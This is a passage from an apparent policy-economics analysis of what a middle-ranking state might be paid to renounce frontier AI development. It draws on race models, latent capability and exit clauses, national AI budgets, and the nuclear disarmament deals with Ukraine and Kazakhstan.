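These models disagree mainly about what happens when one state holds back. In terms of the payment formula, Tan assumes q is zero, so the danger gives a state no reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could make q high. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, because countries in the RAND model choose before the race starts, while those in Tan's model choose when it is nearly over.

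Tan's result also requires the rival to deploy just as early as the waiting country would have. In the same model, more research time makes AGI safer, so if one country's restraint delayed deployment at all, π would rise and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the choice.

For the United States, neither assumption is quite right. If all American companies stopped, the frontier would not advance for roughly seven months, the length of their lead, even if China continued. Restraint would add some safety, but not much if China then passed the old frontier. If China stopped alone, the danger would fall less, because American companies set the frontier and compete with one another. China is therefore closer to Tan's case, unless its restraint led Washington to slow down as well. If both stopped, most of the danger would disappear for as long as the agreement lasted, so a stag hunt describes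 their choice reasonably well if each can see what the other is doing.

Whether rivals race or hold back also depends on the size of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

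However, a modest improvement in inspections could be worse than no improvement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent. They find that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make restraint less stable, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, that temptation disappears and stopping becomes stable again.

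### What the leaders' choices do to M's price

None of the two-player models describes M well, because M is far behind two leading states and its own restraint would hardly slow them. Under the restrained strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. The follower in the world of Subversion does much the same. A pause by the leaders may therefore tempt M to try harder.

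The leaders' restraint affects M's price differently depending on whether M believes in the danger. Suppose a halt by both leaders would raise M's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, because the frontier would stop moving and M could still buy chips. The next table shows M's price today in billions of dollars. The second row uses the earlier example, in which success in the transformation case carries a 15% risk of a $20,000 billion disaster. The leaders would create 12 of those 15 percentage points anyway if they continued.

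| What M believes | Leaders continue | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries no risk of disaster | 50 | 151 |
| Success carries a 15% risk | 32 | 26 |

If M sees no danger, its price triples when the leaders stop, because M then has a much better chance of winning a prize it considers safe. If M believes in the danger and the leaders have stopped, it would not try to build frontier AI in the transformation case, because its own project would create all the risk. The remaining $26 billion of its price comes from the large-premium case. Once the leaders have stopped, persuading M that the danger is real could therefore save the payer $125 billion, far more than if they continued.

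M's price falls further if its signature helps to persuade the leaders to stop. In the transformation case, the AI that foreign suppliers let M use would add $2,000 billion to its output over ten years. If the leaders' development carries a 12% risk of the same disaster, M would be better off by

0.12 × 20,000 − 0.88 × 2,000 = 640 billion dollars

if they stopped. That case has a one-in-ten chance and is three years away, so stopping the leaders for certain is worth about $55 billion to M today. Each percentage point that M's signature adds to the chance of their stopping is worth about $0.55 billion. If M's signature adds five points, its price falls from $32 billion to about $29 billion. The United States or China could change the other's decision by far more than five points, so the benefit to itself of the other's restraint could outweigh much more of what it gave up.

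The terms of the treaty can give M more influence. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when M and nine similar states have all signed, and that the leaders have an 80% chance of stopping if it takes effect and a 20% chance otherwise. If the other nine have signed, M's signature raises that chance by 60 percentage points, which is worth about $33 billion to M. That is slightly more than the value of the option M would give up, so M would gain by signing even without compensation. But M could block the treaty by refusing to sign, and might use that power to demand a payment it doesn't need.

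## What the state keeps: latent capability and exit clauses

M's base price of $50 billion assumes that signing ends M's chance of ever building frontier AI. Few promises would do that. After signing, M might still have latent capability, meaning the skills, computers and institutions that would let it resume development quickly. It might also have a legal right to leave. A state that can restart has sold only part of its option, so

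price of signing = full option − option retained.

Suppose M keeps its best engineers, a research laboratory and some computing power. If it left the agreement, it would need an extra year before it could make an attempt, and its chance of success would be 0.15 instead of 0.2. An attempt in the large-premium case would then lose $5 billion on average (0.15 × 300 − 50), so M would decline. In the transformation case it would still gain $400 billion (0.15 × 3,000 − 50). A one-in-ten chance of that gain in four years is worth

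0.1 × 400 / 1.05⁴ = 33 billion dollars today.

M keeps an option worth $33 billion and should ask for about $17 billion to sign. About $13 billion of that payment compensates for the lower chance of success in the transformation case, and nearly $3 billion for the large-premium case, where an attempt no longer makes sense. The year's delay accounts for less than $2 billion, provided that M can still win the prize a year later.

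### Nuclear hedging and Japan

Many states kept part of their nuclear option in this way. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite called this strategy "nuclear hedging" and placed it between pursuing nuclear weapons and dismantling the means to make them. He thought hedging helped explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared.

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) distinguishes hedging, which is deliberate, from latency, in which a state acquires relevant skills and materials through a civilian programme without meaning to create a weapons option. The most advanced hedgers are "threshold" states, which could make a nuclear device within three to six months of deciding to. The NPT leaves room for hedging because its supporters believed that states would renounce the bomb only if they kept an option for emergencies. Members may produce and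 store weapons-usable material under inspection, and may leave on 90 days' notice. States therefore had to give up only part of their weapons option, which made joining a much smaller sacrifice.

Japan is the usual example of latent capability. It had 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, 9.9 tons of it in Japan, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects all of Japan's nuclear material, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff quote a 1969 study in which foreign ministry officials wrote that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential" to make nuclear weapons whether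 or not it joined the NPT.

Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, is more sceptical. He argues that nobody can prove that Japan's leaders ever coordinated such a strategy, and that every known government study of a Japanese bomb advised against it. Japan has not fully mastered the detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation that a weapon needs. Its law limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, and China, North Korea or Russia would probably notice a weapons programme and might retaliate before it was finished. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, warns that analysts have often mistaken activities with other motives for plans to build a bomb.

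When estimating what a state gives up, these obstacles matter more than its present intentions. If M could restart, its next government could choose to do so even if the present one had no plans to. But a large stock of one ingredient is a poor guide to whether a restart would succeed when others are missing.

### The "AI latency" proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, cite Japan as a model for what they call "AI latency". They think Europe can't afford to compete at the frontier, but would have no fallback if it relied entirely on foreign models. Their answer is to keep the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. A coalition of willing countries, each with some open-source AI capability already, would need five things:

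1. A permanent laboratory that adapts leading open-weight models and distils them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already adapts open models.
2. Shared computing power and high-quality datasets on the coalition's own territory.
3. Engineers who understand every stage of building a model, from preparing data to testing and deployment.
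4. Governments that buy some open-source systems and regularly practise switching between suppliers.
5. An agreed trigger for a rapid build-up.

The trigger would work like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest the trigger might be a sudden export restriction or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. They fear that without agreement in advance, governments would still be arguing when they needed to act.

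The American cut-off of June 2026 came a month after they published the proposal and would probably have met their test. But access returned after 19 days, too soon for a new model to have helped. Countries could have coped better by switching to another supplier. Ito (2026) argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* that governments need to be able to evaluate and switch between several frontier models more than they need to own one.

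A good-enough model could keep hospitals and ministries running during a longer cut-off. Defence is more demanding. Woodward and Rogoyski note that competent defensive AI is getting cheaper, but offensive capability at the frontier is improving quickly. Attackers' existing advantages will grow if they always have better models than defenders.

A good-enough model would not give M back its chance of reaching the frontier either. M's promise covers only frontier development, so M could adopt the whole proposal after signing. The analyst should count most of the benefit as protection against a cut-off. That protection makes a national frontier developer less valuable to M in the first place. The retained option should include only the engineers, computers and institutions that would help with a later attempt at the frontier. A treaty with a much lower compute limit, such as the one Scher and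 colleagues drafted, would probably prevent M from training a good-enough model from scratch.

### How latent capability ages

Plutonium keeps far better than AI chips. According to figures from Japan's Cabinet Office, radioactive decay removed about 2.3 kilograms, or 0.03%, of the 7.7 tons in Japan's reprocessing and fuel plants in 2025. If the largest data centres keep growing at their recent pace, a cluster with a tenth of the leader's computing power today will have less than 1% of the leader's power in two years. Engineers' skills also go out of date if they can't work on the newest systems.

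If the frontier moved so far that M's chance after restarting was only 0.05, M's retained option would be worth about $8 billion, and its price for signing would rise to $42 billion. M could slow the decline in the option's value by paying to maintain its capability. Ward-Jackson and McBride point out that the same engineers would do useful work in peacetime, so only the extra cost of staying ready counts. At $1 billion a year for four years, that cost would reduce the value of the $33 billion option by about $3.5 billion and raise M's price to about $21 billion.

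A treaty that freezes the frontier for everyone has the opposite effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. These times are illustrative and assume that computing power doubles every six months. M is further behind than this follower, but restarting would also get easier for M each year that the frontier stood still and its own stock of chips grew.

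M's price therefore depends on who else stops. If the leaders continue, M gives up nearly its whole option by making a permanent promise, because its latent capability soon becomes obsolete. If everyone stops, M keeps more of the option and can accept a lower price. The payer would have to limit M's chips as well as its training runs to prevent the promise from losing value over time.

### What a right to leave is worth

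Latent capability has value only if M can use it. If there were a 50% chance that sanctions or attacks would stop M's programme after M left, the retained option would be worth half as much, and M's price would rise from $17 billion to about $34 billion.

The length of the treaty matters too. Suppose M signs for five years and can make an attempt as soon as the treaty expires. M's only certain loss is the two years between learning what AI has become and being free to act. The next table shows M's price for different chances of success by then.

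| M's chance when the treaty expires | Retained option ($ billion) | Price of signing ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 31 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 42 |

A short treaty can cost almost as much as a permanent one if it ends when M can no longer catch up.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An extension would raise M's $19 billion price to about $22 billion, even if its chance stayed at 0.15.

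The conditions for relaxing the limit are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may still be dangerous when that date arrives. A condition based on progress in safety research and society's readiness would track the danger better, but members might disagree about whether the progress was sufficient. If the limits ended only once a particular state joined a joint global AI project, that state could keep them in force by staying out. M should count the treaty as longer than its official term if the condition is vague or another state can block it.

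Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice after "extraordinary events". He imagines an outsider that has just bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period might lose their lead before they could respond. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in one study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

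The NPT and several arms-control treaties allow a member to withdraw only if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A transformation of the world economy by AI would almost certainly qualify, and that case accounts for 95% of the value of M's option. A treaty with such a clause could therefore let M keep nearly all the value of its latent capability.

But other states may not accept a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. Powerful states can use exit clauses more safely than weak ones, so M should place less value on a right to withdraw that it might have to exercise against the wishes of the United States or China.

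The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent a state from restarting frontier AI development by withdrawing. A departing state would lose its large chip clusters, and inspectors would have to certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it then worked on superintelligence, the treaty's threat of force would still apply. Members could also require locks that prevent new chips from working without other countries' approval, or keep important computers in third countries. Under such terms, M would retain almost nothing and should ask for close to the full $50 billion.

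A payer might instead demand its money back, with interest, if M left. M would expect to leave only in the transformation case, so this clause would raise its price from $17 billion to just about $19 billion. The clause would be a weak deterrent, because M would owe about $23 billion in year four and expect to gain $400 billion from its attempt.

### Buying a longer restart time

When M keeps more, the payer gets less. The table assumes, as in an earlier example, that the payer would give $3 billion for each percentage point that M's promise takes off M's 20% chance of success. Amounts are in billions of dollars today.

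| What M could do after leaving | Chance of success | M's price | Worth to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after one year | 0.15 | 17 | 15 |
| Restart after two years | 0.12 | 26 | 24 |
| Restart after three years | 0.08 | 36 | 36 |
| Never restart | 0 | 50 | 60 |

The one-year restart costs a third as much as full renunciation but removes only a quarter of M's chance. At these values, the payer gains more than it spends only if it buys full renunciation, which costs $2.5 billion per percentage point removed, compared with $3.4 billion for the one-year restart. Full renunciation costs less per point partly because a state that can never restart also saves the cost of an attempt.

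The comparison changes if the payer values the delay itself, because a longer restart gives it more time to negotiate, restrict chip sales or resume its own programme. If each year of warning is worth $4 billion, the three-year restart is worth $48 billion to the payer and leaves it $12 billion ahead, compared with $10 billion for full renunciation.

M may also be unable to deliver full renunciation, because its engineers won't forget what they know. A payer that spent $50 billion on full renunciation but got a one-year restart time would have bought something worth $15 billion, or $19 billion with the year of warning. The payer may do better to pay for a restart time that inspectors can check.

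### What inspectors could see

Levite and Dalton list five things a nuclear threshold state needs: fissile material, the ability to design and assemble a warhead, a delivery vehicle, armed forces able to operate the weapons, and a political strategy. The IAEA's mandate covers only the fissile material and related activities. Outside analysts also concentrate on the material because it is hard to make and comparatively easy to measure, but they can badly misjudge a state that is ahead or behind in the other four.

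An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem. Some of the assets that would help M restart are large and fixed, while others fit on a hard drive.

| What M might keep | How long it stays useful | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations and data-centre buildings | Decades | Nearly everything |
| AI chips | A few years | Declared clusters, but perhaps not small hidden ones |
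| Contracts for computing power abroad | Until they expire or a government blocks them | Little without the supplier's records |
| A national laboratory | As long as M funds it | Staff numbers and budget, but only some of the research |
| Engineers' know-how | A few years without practice | Where people work, but not how good they are |
| Trained models, code and datasets | Months to years | Very little, because they are easy to copy and hide |
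| A government plan to restart | Until the government changes its mind | Almost nothing |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, but an inspector who only counted them could underestimate or overestimate M's latent capability. M might have few chips and an excellent team that could start work as soon as a shipment arrived. Or it might have a large cluster that its banks and hospitals couldn't do without. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for alternatives that are still technically, contractually and organisationally feasible, and warns that an inventory of national assets isn't enough to tell whether a state can change course.

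M has a reason to understate the capability it keeps while negotiating the price, and perhaps to advertise it later to win concessions. Fuhrmann (2026) argues in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that such leverage works best for states that can reassure others that they aren't determined to arm. The payer can protect itself by assuming that M will keep its skills and software, and by basing the payment on limits on chips and data centres that inspectors can verify.

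## What national AI spending reveals

M's price of $50 billion depends on invented probabilities and values, but an analyst can check it against what governments now spend on AI. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people value from what they choose to pay for. If a driver pays $300 for an airbag that lowers her risk of death by one in 10,000, she acts as if her life were worth at least $3 million.

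A government that pays to keep a chance at frontier AI must likewise think the chance is worth at least what it pays. If it spends c on a programme that raises its chance of success by d, then

value of success ≥ c / d.

Spending $5 billion to raise the chance of success by two percentage points implies that success is worth at least $250 billion ($5 billion / 0.02). M's decision tree uses the same rule to decide whether an attempt is worth making. An attempt that costs $50 billion and has a 0.2 chance of success is worth making only if success is worth more than $250 billion.

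In the formula, d is the government's own estimate, when it made the decision, of the chance it was paying for. Governments rarely publish one, so the analyst has to guess it from the state's chips, power and talent. The c should include only what the government pays for that chance. If the $5 billion also buys computers worth $2 billion to M's universities, c is $3 billion and the floor drops to $150 billion.

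The result is a minimum value for success, not the price of renouncing. If success is worth exactly $250 billion, the programme only breaks even, and a government that hasn't started it would lose nothing by giving it up. Once it has spent the $5 billion, renouncing would mean losing a chance worth $5 billion, so its price for renouncing rises.

### What governments are paying for

The table lists some recent commitments. The South Korean figure comes from Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the Japanese one from Chen (2026), *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, and the Indian one from Sahdev (2026), *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Joshi gives the Emirati figure, and Christoph describes the Swiss and European programmes. Each share is the total divided by one year's GDP, rounded. The Swiss share assumes that an hour on a GPU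 (an AI chip) costs $2.

| State or bloc | Amount and period | Share of GDP | Whose money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $3.5 billion, starting in 2027 | 0.2% | Public, and companies must match it | Chips and data for a frontier model |
| Japan | Up to $6.2 billion over five years | 0.15% | Public, alongside 44 private and other investors | A model for robots and the computers to train it |
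| India | About $1.1 billion over five years from 2024 | 0.03% | Public | Subsidised computing, national models and other support |
| United Arab Emirates | $148 billion since the start of 2024 | 27% | Largely sovereign wealth funds | AI investments at home and abroad |
| Switzerland | Over 10 million GPU hours | Under 0.01% | Public | One open research model |
| European Union | No sum, only a proposed target | n/a | Not specified | Three times today's data-centre capacity in five to seven years |

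Only the South Korean programme is clearly an attempt to close the gap with the frontier, but its headline figure is misleading. President Lee Jae Myung announced 21.3 trillion won, or about $16 billion, for 2027. According to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026), that money is for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", which runs robots and other machines. A separate 4.7 trillion won is for a national frontier model (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). Using the headline figure in the formula would make the floor four and a half times too high.

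Much AI spending also pays for adoption. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) breaks down the 9.4 trillion won AI budget that South Korea's science ministry proposed for 2027. About 5.6 trillion won is for leading models and technology. Another 1.9 trillion is for AI services, including 250 billion for chatbots and agents that every citizen can use. Spending on services shows that a government values using AI, but M could keep using AI after it signed.

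Announcements can exceed what governments eventually spend. Japan has committed only 387.3 billion of its 1 trillion yen so far, and the rest depends on the project's progress. If there is an even chance that Japan will stop after the first stage, its expected spending is about $4.3 billion, not $6.2 billion. Legislators can also cut a plan. South Korea's money for frontier AI was to come from a new Future Fund (이데일리, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, 2026). The National Assembly cut the fund's projects by 6.4 trillion won when it passed the budget on 2 December (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026). The ministry's AI total was still 9.4 trillion won the next day (김, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, 2026), so the frontier project probably kept most of its money.

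Google has committed $15 billion over five years to an initiative linking America and India, according to ORF America's *How the United States and India Can Overcome the Sovereign Compute Trap*. That is more than ten times the budget of India's national AI programme, but it is not evidence of what India's government would pay for a frontier developer, because Google is a private investor and presumably expects a return.

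The companies that sell the equipment also encourage governments to buy it. Christoph notes that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has urged governments since early 2024 to make sure their countries produce their own AI. In July 2026 Huang appeared at the launch of Noetra, the company building Japan's model, and said the infrastructure should be built in Japan, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026). Noetra plans to install about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A government that has accepted a vendor's optimistic view of its chances may spend a lot even if it doesn't value success especially highly.

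### India and the Emirates

The first head of the IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, told ThePrint that sovereign AI was as strategic as atomic energy or space technology. The mission's budget is modest by comparison, and more than 40% of it subsidises computing. Joshi reports that all 38,000 of the mission's GPUs came from American firms. Sarvam, the best-known model the mission supports, is meant to cover all 22 national languages, and rural patients can use it to consult doctors over WhatsApp.

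These purchases are useful, but they do little to improve India's chance of reaching the frontier. By August 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which is less than Switzerland used on a single model. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that some of the subsidised suppliers may also serve foreign customers. Sahdev objects that computing is getting cheaper anyway, and argues that India should spend more on data in its own languages.

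The Emirates' $148 billion is far too large to treat as the cost of a chance at the frontier, because sovereign wealth funds expect to earn returns on what they invest. If the full sum were the cost of raising the probability of success by five percentage points, the formula would put the minimum value of success at nearly $3 trillion, more than five times the country's yearly output. If $140 billion would earn as much as other investments, the cost is only $8 billion and the minimum is $160 billion.

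Some national AI spending also buys access to American technology. Joshi recounts that the Biden administration put the Emirates on an export restrictions list in 2023 because of their ties to Chinese firms. The Emirates then reduced those ties and came to depend more on Washington. They now host American supercomputers and invest in American companies, partly to secure their access to frontier models. Joshi concludes that full independence is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", in which they build strength in particular areas and spread their dependence among partners. A state following that strategy may spend heavily on AI and still lose little by promising not to build at the frontier, as long as it keeps its access to frontier models.

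### Christoph's tests

Christoph suggests that a finance ministry ask three questions before it approves spending on AI:

1. Which national objective would the capability serve, and through what steps?
2. How much bargaining power would it create, and could the country use it?
3. What would the same money achieve in its next-best use?

When spending is meant to buy an option, he warns that "options have prices and expiry dates". A government that can't say what its option costs or what it might lead to hasn't made a case for the investment. An analyst can use the same questions to help decide how much of a budget belongs in c.

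Switzerland's Apertus model shows why interpreting AI spending requires knowing its objective. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on public machines and released it openly in September 2025. Anyone can use it, so Switzerland can't withhold it or trade access to it. Christoph would count it as research or as a way to influence technical standards. At $2 per GPU hour, the computing would have cost about $20 million. An analyst who treated Apertus as an attempt at the frontier with a one-in-100,000 chance of success would conclude that Switzerland valued success at $2 trillion or more. It is more sensible to conclude that Switzerland was paying for something other than a chance at the frontier.

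In 2024, a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR for $6 billion. JSR makes photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs to print circuits on silicon wafers. Christoph argues that the purchase added little to Japan's bargaining power, because export laws already gave the government control. Japan had used that control in 2019 to restrict exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea. The restrictions cost Japan no public money, but they led South Korea to find other suppliers.

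In May 2026 Reuters reported that the fund was considering selling JSR. Christoph takes this as a sign that Japan sees its leverage as an investment to sell at the right moment. That may be too harsh, since the interested buyers are Japanese and the fund's stated aim was to consolidate the industry. But if Japan gets its $6 billion back, the leverage will have cost it only the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At an assumed 5% a year for two years, that is about $0.6 billion. An analyst should use this figure for c rather than the purchase price.

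### Applying the formula to South Korea

South Korea's frontier project is a better test, because its main purpose is to build models and the country's GDP is close to M's $2 trillion. Nam reports that the government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion on training data. The government would take shares in the project so the public could benefit from any profits. Companies have to match the government's money, which would bring the total to about $7 billion.

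M's $50 billion attempt gave it a 20% chance of success. At the same rate, $7 billion would give almost a 3% chance, but a smaller attempt would probably do worse. The Korean chips would cost about $2.9 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion. A chance of success between 0.2% and 3% seems reasonable. The next table shows how much success would have to be worth, in billions of dollars, to justify the government's $3.5 billion.

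| What the government expects | d = 0.2 points | d = 1 point | d = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other benefits | 1,750 | 350 | 117 |
| Half the money back through profits and other uses | 875 | 175 | 58 |

By M's estimates, a frontier developer is worth $402 billion on average. At that value, and with no other benefits, the Korean project would be worth its cost if it added at least 0.9 points. The spending is therefore compatible with the estimate for M, but also with a value several times higher or lower.

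The government may also have a less ambitious goal. Officials say the model should compete with the leading Chinese open models, which still trail the best closed ones. If the government gives itself a 30% chance of succeeding, the spending implies only that it values such a model at $12 billion. M could download a similar model for free, so most of that value would come from independence, skills and protection against a cut-off.

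It isn't clear how carefully the government weighed any of this. On 6 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told legislators that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the president's office and finance officials. *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) reports that he said the project was still at the "ideation" stage and some of the minutes were not yet in order. A budget can reflect one minister's enthusiasm, and a government that expects to negotiate might spend money as a bluff.

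### Why a state might spend little

If a state spends nothing on frontier AI, its spending implies a lower bound of zero on the value of success, but the actual value could still be high. M has no frontier programme, yet its right to start one later is worth $50 billion. Refusing a particular programme is more informative. If a government turns down a $5 billion programme that it thinks would raise its chance of success by two percentage points, either it values success at less than $250 billion or it prefers to wait.

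The next table describes three governments that would each reject a $5 billion programme.

| Reason for refusing | Value of success ($ billion) | Points added | Worth of the programme ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Low chance | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Trust in foreign supply | 69 | 5 | 3.5 |

The third government thinks a developer would be worth $1,000 billion if foreign suppliers cut it off and $20 billion if they didn't. It sees a 5% chance of a cut-off, so the average value is $69 billion. If an episode like the one in June 2026 raised that chance to 20%, the average would rise to $216 billion and the programme would be worth nearly $11 billion. This government might start building soon after a cut-off, while the second would need a breakthrough that improved its odds. A payer could lower the third government's price with a believable guarantee of access, but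 this would lower the first government's price much less, because that government already sees little value in owning a developer.

Advice to governments often assumes that they have little chance of building frontier AI and can rely on others to supply it. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that most countries can't build frontier AI and should secure access to it instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that for states behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. A government that follows this advice will spend little on building frontier models even if it thinks AI will transform its economy.

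Changes in spending can help to separate the explanations. South Korea proposed its frontier project in September 2026, after the June cut-off, and a vice minister said that Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April had moved the competition into a new phase. This suggests that the government had come to see more value in a national developer or more risk in relying on foreign ones. But it may simply have had more money, because a semiconductor boom had brought in extra tax revenue, which the Future Fund was set up to spend, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Even so, South Korea will spend 72.6 trillion won on defence in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%* (2026), and the frontier project is equal to only about 6% of that.

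## What states received for giving up nuclear weapons

No state has yet sold a promise to stay out of frontier AI, but several have given up nuclear weapons, or programmes to build them, in return for money, fuel or relief from sanctions. These deals are more direct evidence of a state's reservation price than budgets are, because a government that freely accepts a payment receives at least that price.

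### Ukraine

The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, more than 4,500 weapons, in Ukraine, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). The tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, had gone to Russia by May 1992. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers.

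Ukraine could not use this arsenal freely. Both governments said that a launch needed orders from Moscow and Kyiv, but the historian Mariana Budjeryn concludes that only Moscow could authorise one. Keeping the weapons would also have been expensive. Pifer (2011), an American diplomat in the negotiations, recounts in *The Trilateral Process* that Ukrainian officials and missile officers spent a day working out what an independent force would need. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, Ukraine had no test site, and new facilities would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

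Under the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would return the uranium in them as fuel for Ukrainian power stations, after deducting the cost of conversion. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. By March it had raised its offer to $700 million, half for dismantling and half for the economy.

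Another part of the payment was secret. Ukraine wanted compensation for the tactical weapons it had already handed over, and Russia agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debt. Moscow feared that a public promise would bring similar demands from other former Soviet republics, so the three presidents recorded the promise in private letters. The fear was reasonable, since *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995) records that within days of the Trilateral Statement an adviser to Belarus's leader asked for $500 million for that country's tactical weapons. Russia and Ukraine later settled on $400–520 million.

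The fuel's value is harder to establish, but Skootsky's chronology allows a rough estimate. In 1994 the United States contracted to buy 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from Russia for $12 billion, or $24 million a ton. It reportedly planned to buy another 50 tons taken from the weapons in Ukraine. At the same price, the 50 tons would have been worth $1.2 billion before conversion costs.

The fuel, debt relief and American aid were worth about $2.4 billion in total. American consumer prices have risen about 2.2-fold since 1994, so this is about $5.3 billion in today's money. The original $2.4 billion was about 4.6% of Ukraine's GDP at the time, which was roughly $52 billion at market exchange rates.

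Of this, only the $350 million of economic aid, about 0.7% of Ukraine's GDP, can be counted as a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons. The fuel and debt relief paid Ukraine for its uranium, and the dismantling money covered work that Ukraine needed only because it was disarming. Other accounts differ; Smith and Talmazan (2018), for example, put Washington's payment at half a billion dollars.

Both sides largely kept their commitments. The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline, and the fuel arrived with only minor delays. However, according to NTI, a Ukrainian national fund was supposed to receive about $800 million from the electricity the fuel produced, but it got only a small fraction because the currency lost so much of its value.

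The security promises fared much worse. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. American negotiators had already put on record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts meant only "assurance" in English. Pifer notes that the promises mostly repeated commitments the three countries had already made elsewhere. The memorandum did not specify what would happen if one of the three broke its promises, as Russia did in 2014 and again in 2022.

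In 1994 few people in Kyiv expected a major Russian attack. Suppose officials saw a 1% chance of an invasion costing $500 billion and were certain nuclear weapons would prevent it. The weapons would then have been worth $5 billion to them, probably less than the cost of keeping them. At a 20% chance, the weapons would have been worth $100 billion, more than 40 times what Ukraine received. A recent poll reported by the Kyiv Independent found that most Ukrainians support having nuclear weapons again.

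However, Ukraine might not have been safer if it had kept the weapons. Pifer and colleagues point out that keeping them would have blocked Western aid and a partnership with NATO. To maintain them, Ukraine would also have needed either Russia's help or a costly fuel industry of its own, while its economy was collapsing.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan inherited 40 bombers and 104 heavy missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads. It never pressed its claim to these weapons as hard as Ukraine did, but it wanted payment. The Trilateral Statement, printed in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), promised "fair and timely compensation" for the uranium in Kazakhstan's warheads as well as Ukraine's. A month later, Kazakhstan had shipped 12 missiles to Russia but had stopped shipping the rest because the two countries disagreed about the amount of compensation.

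In February 1994, President Clinton pledged Kazakhstan $396 million in economic aid and said he could add $85 million for dismantling weapons, on top of $91 million promised the year before. The total of $572 million, about $1.3 billion in today's money, was 2.7% of Kazakhstan's GDP of about $21 billion. The economic aid alone was 1.9% of GDP, nearly three times Ukraine's share, although Kazakhstan had bargained less. Aid as a share of GDP therefore did not simply follow the number of warheads or how hard each state bargained.

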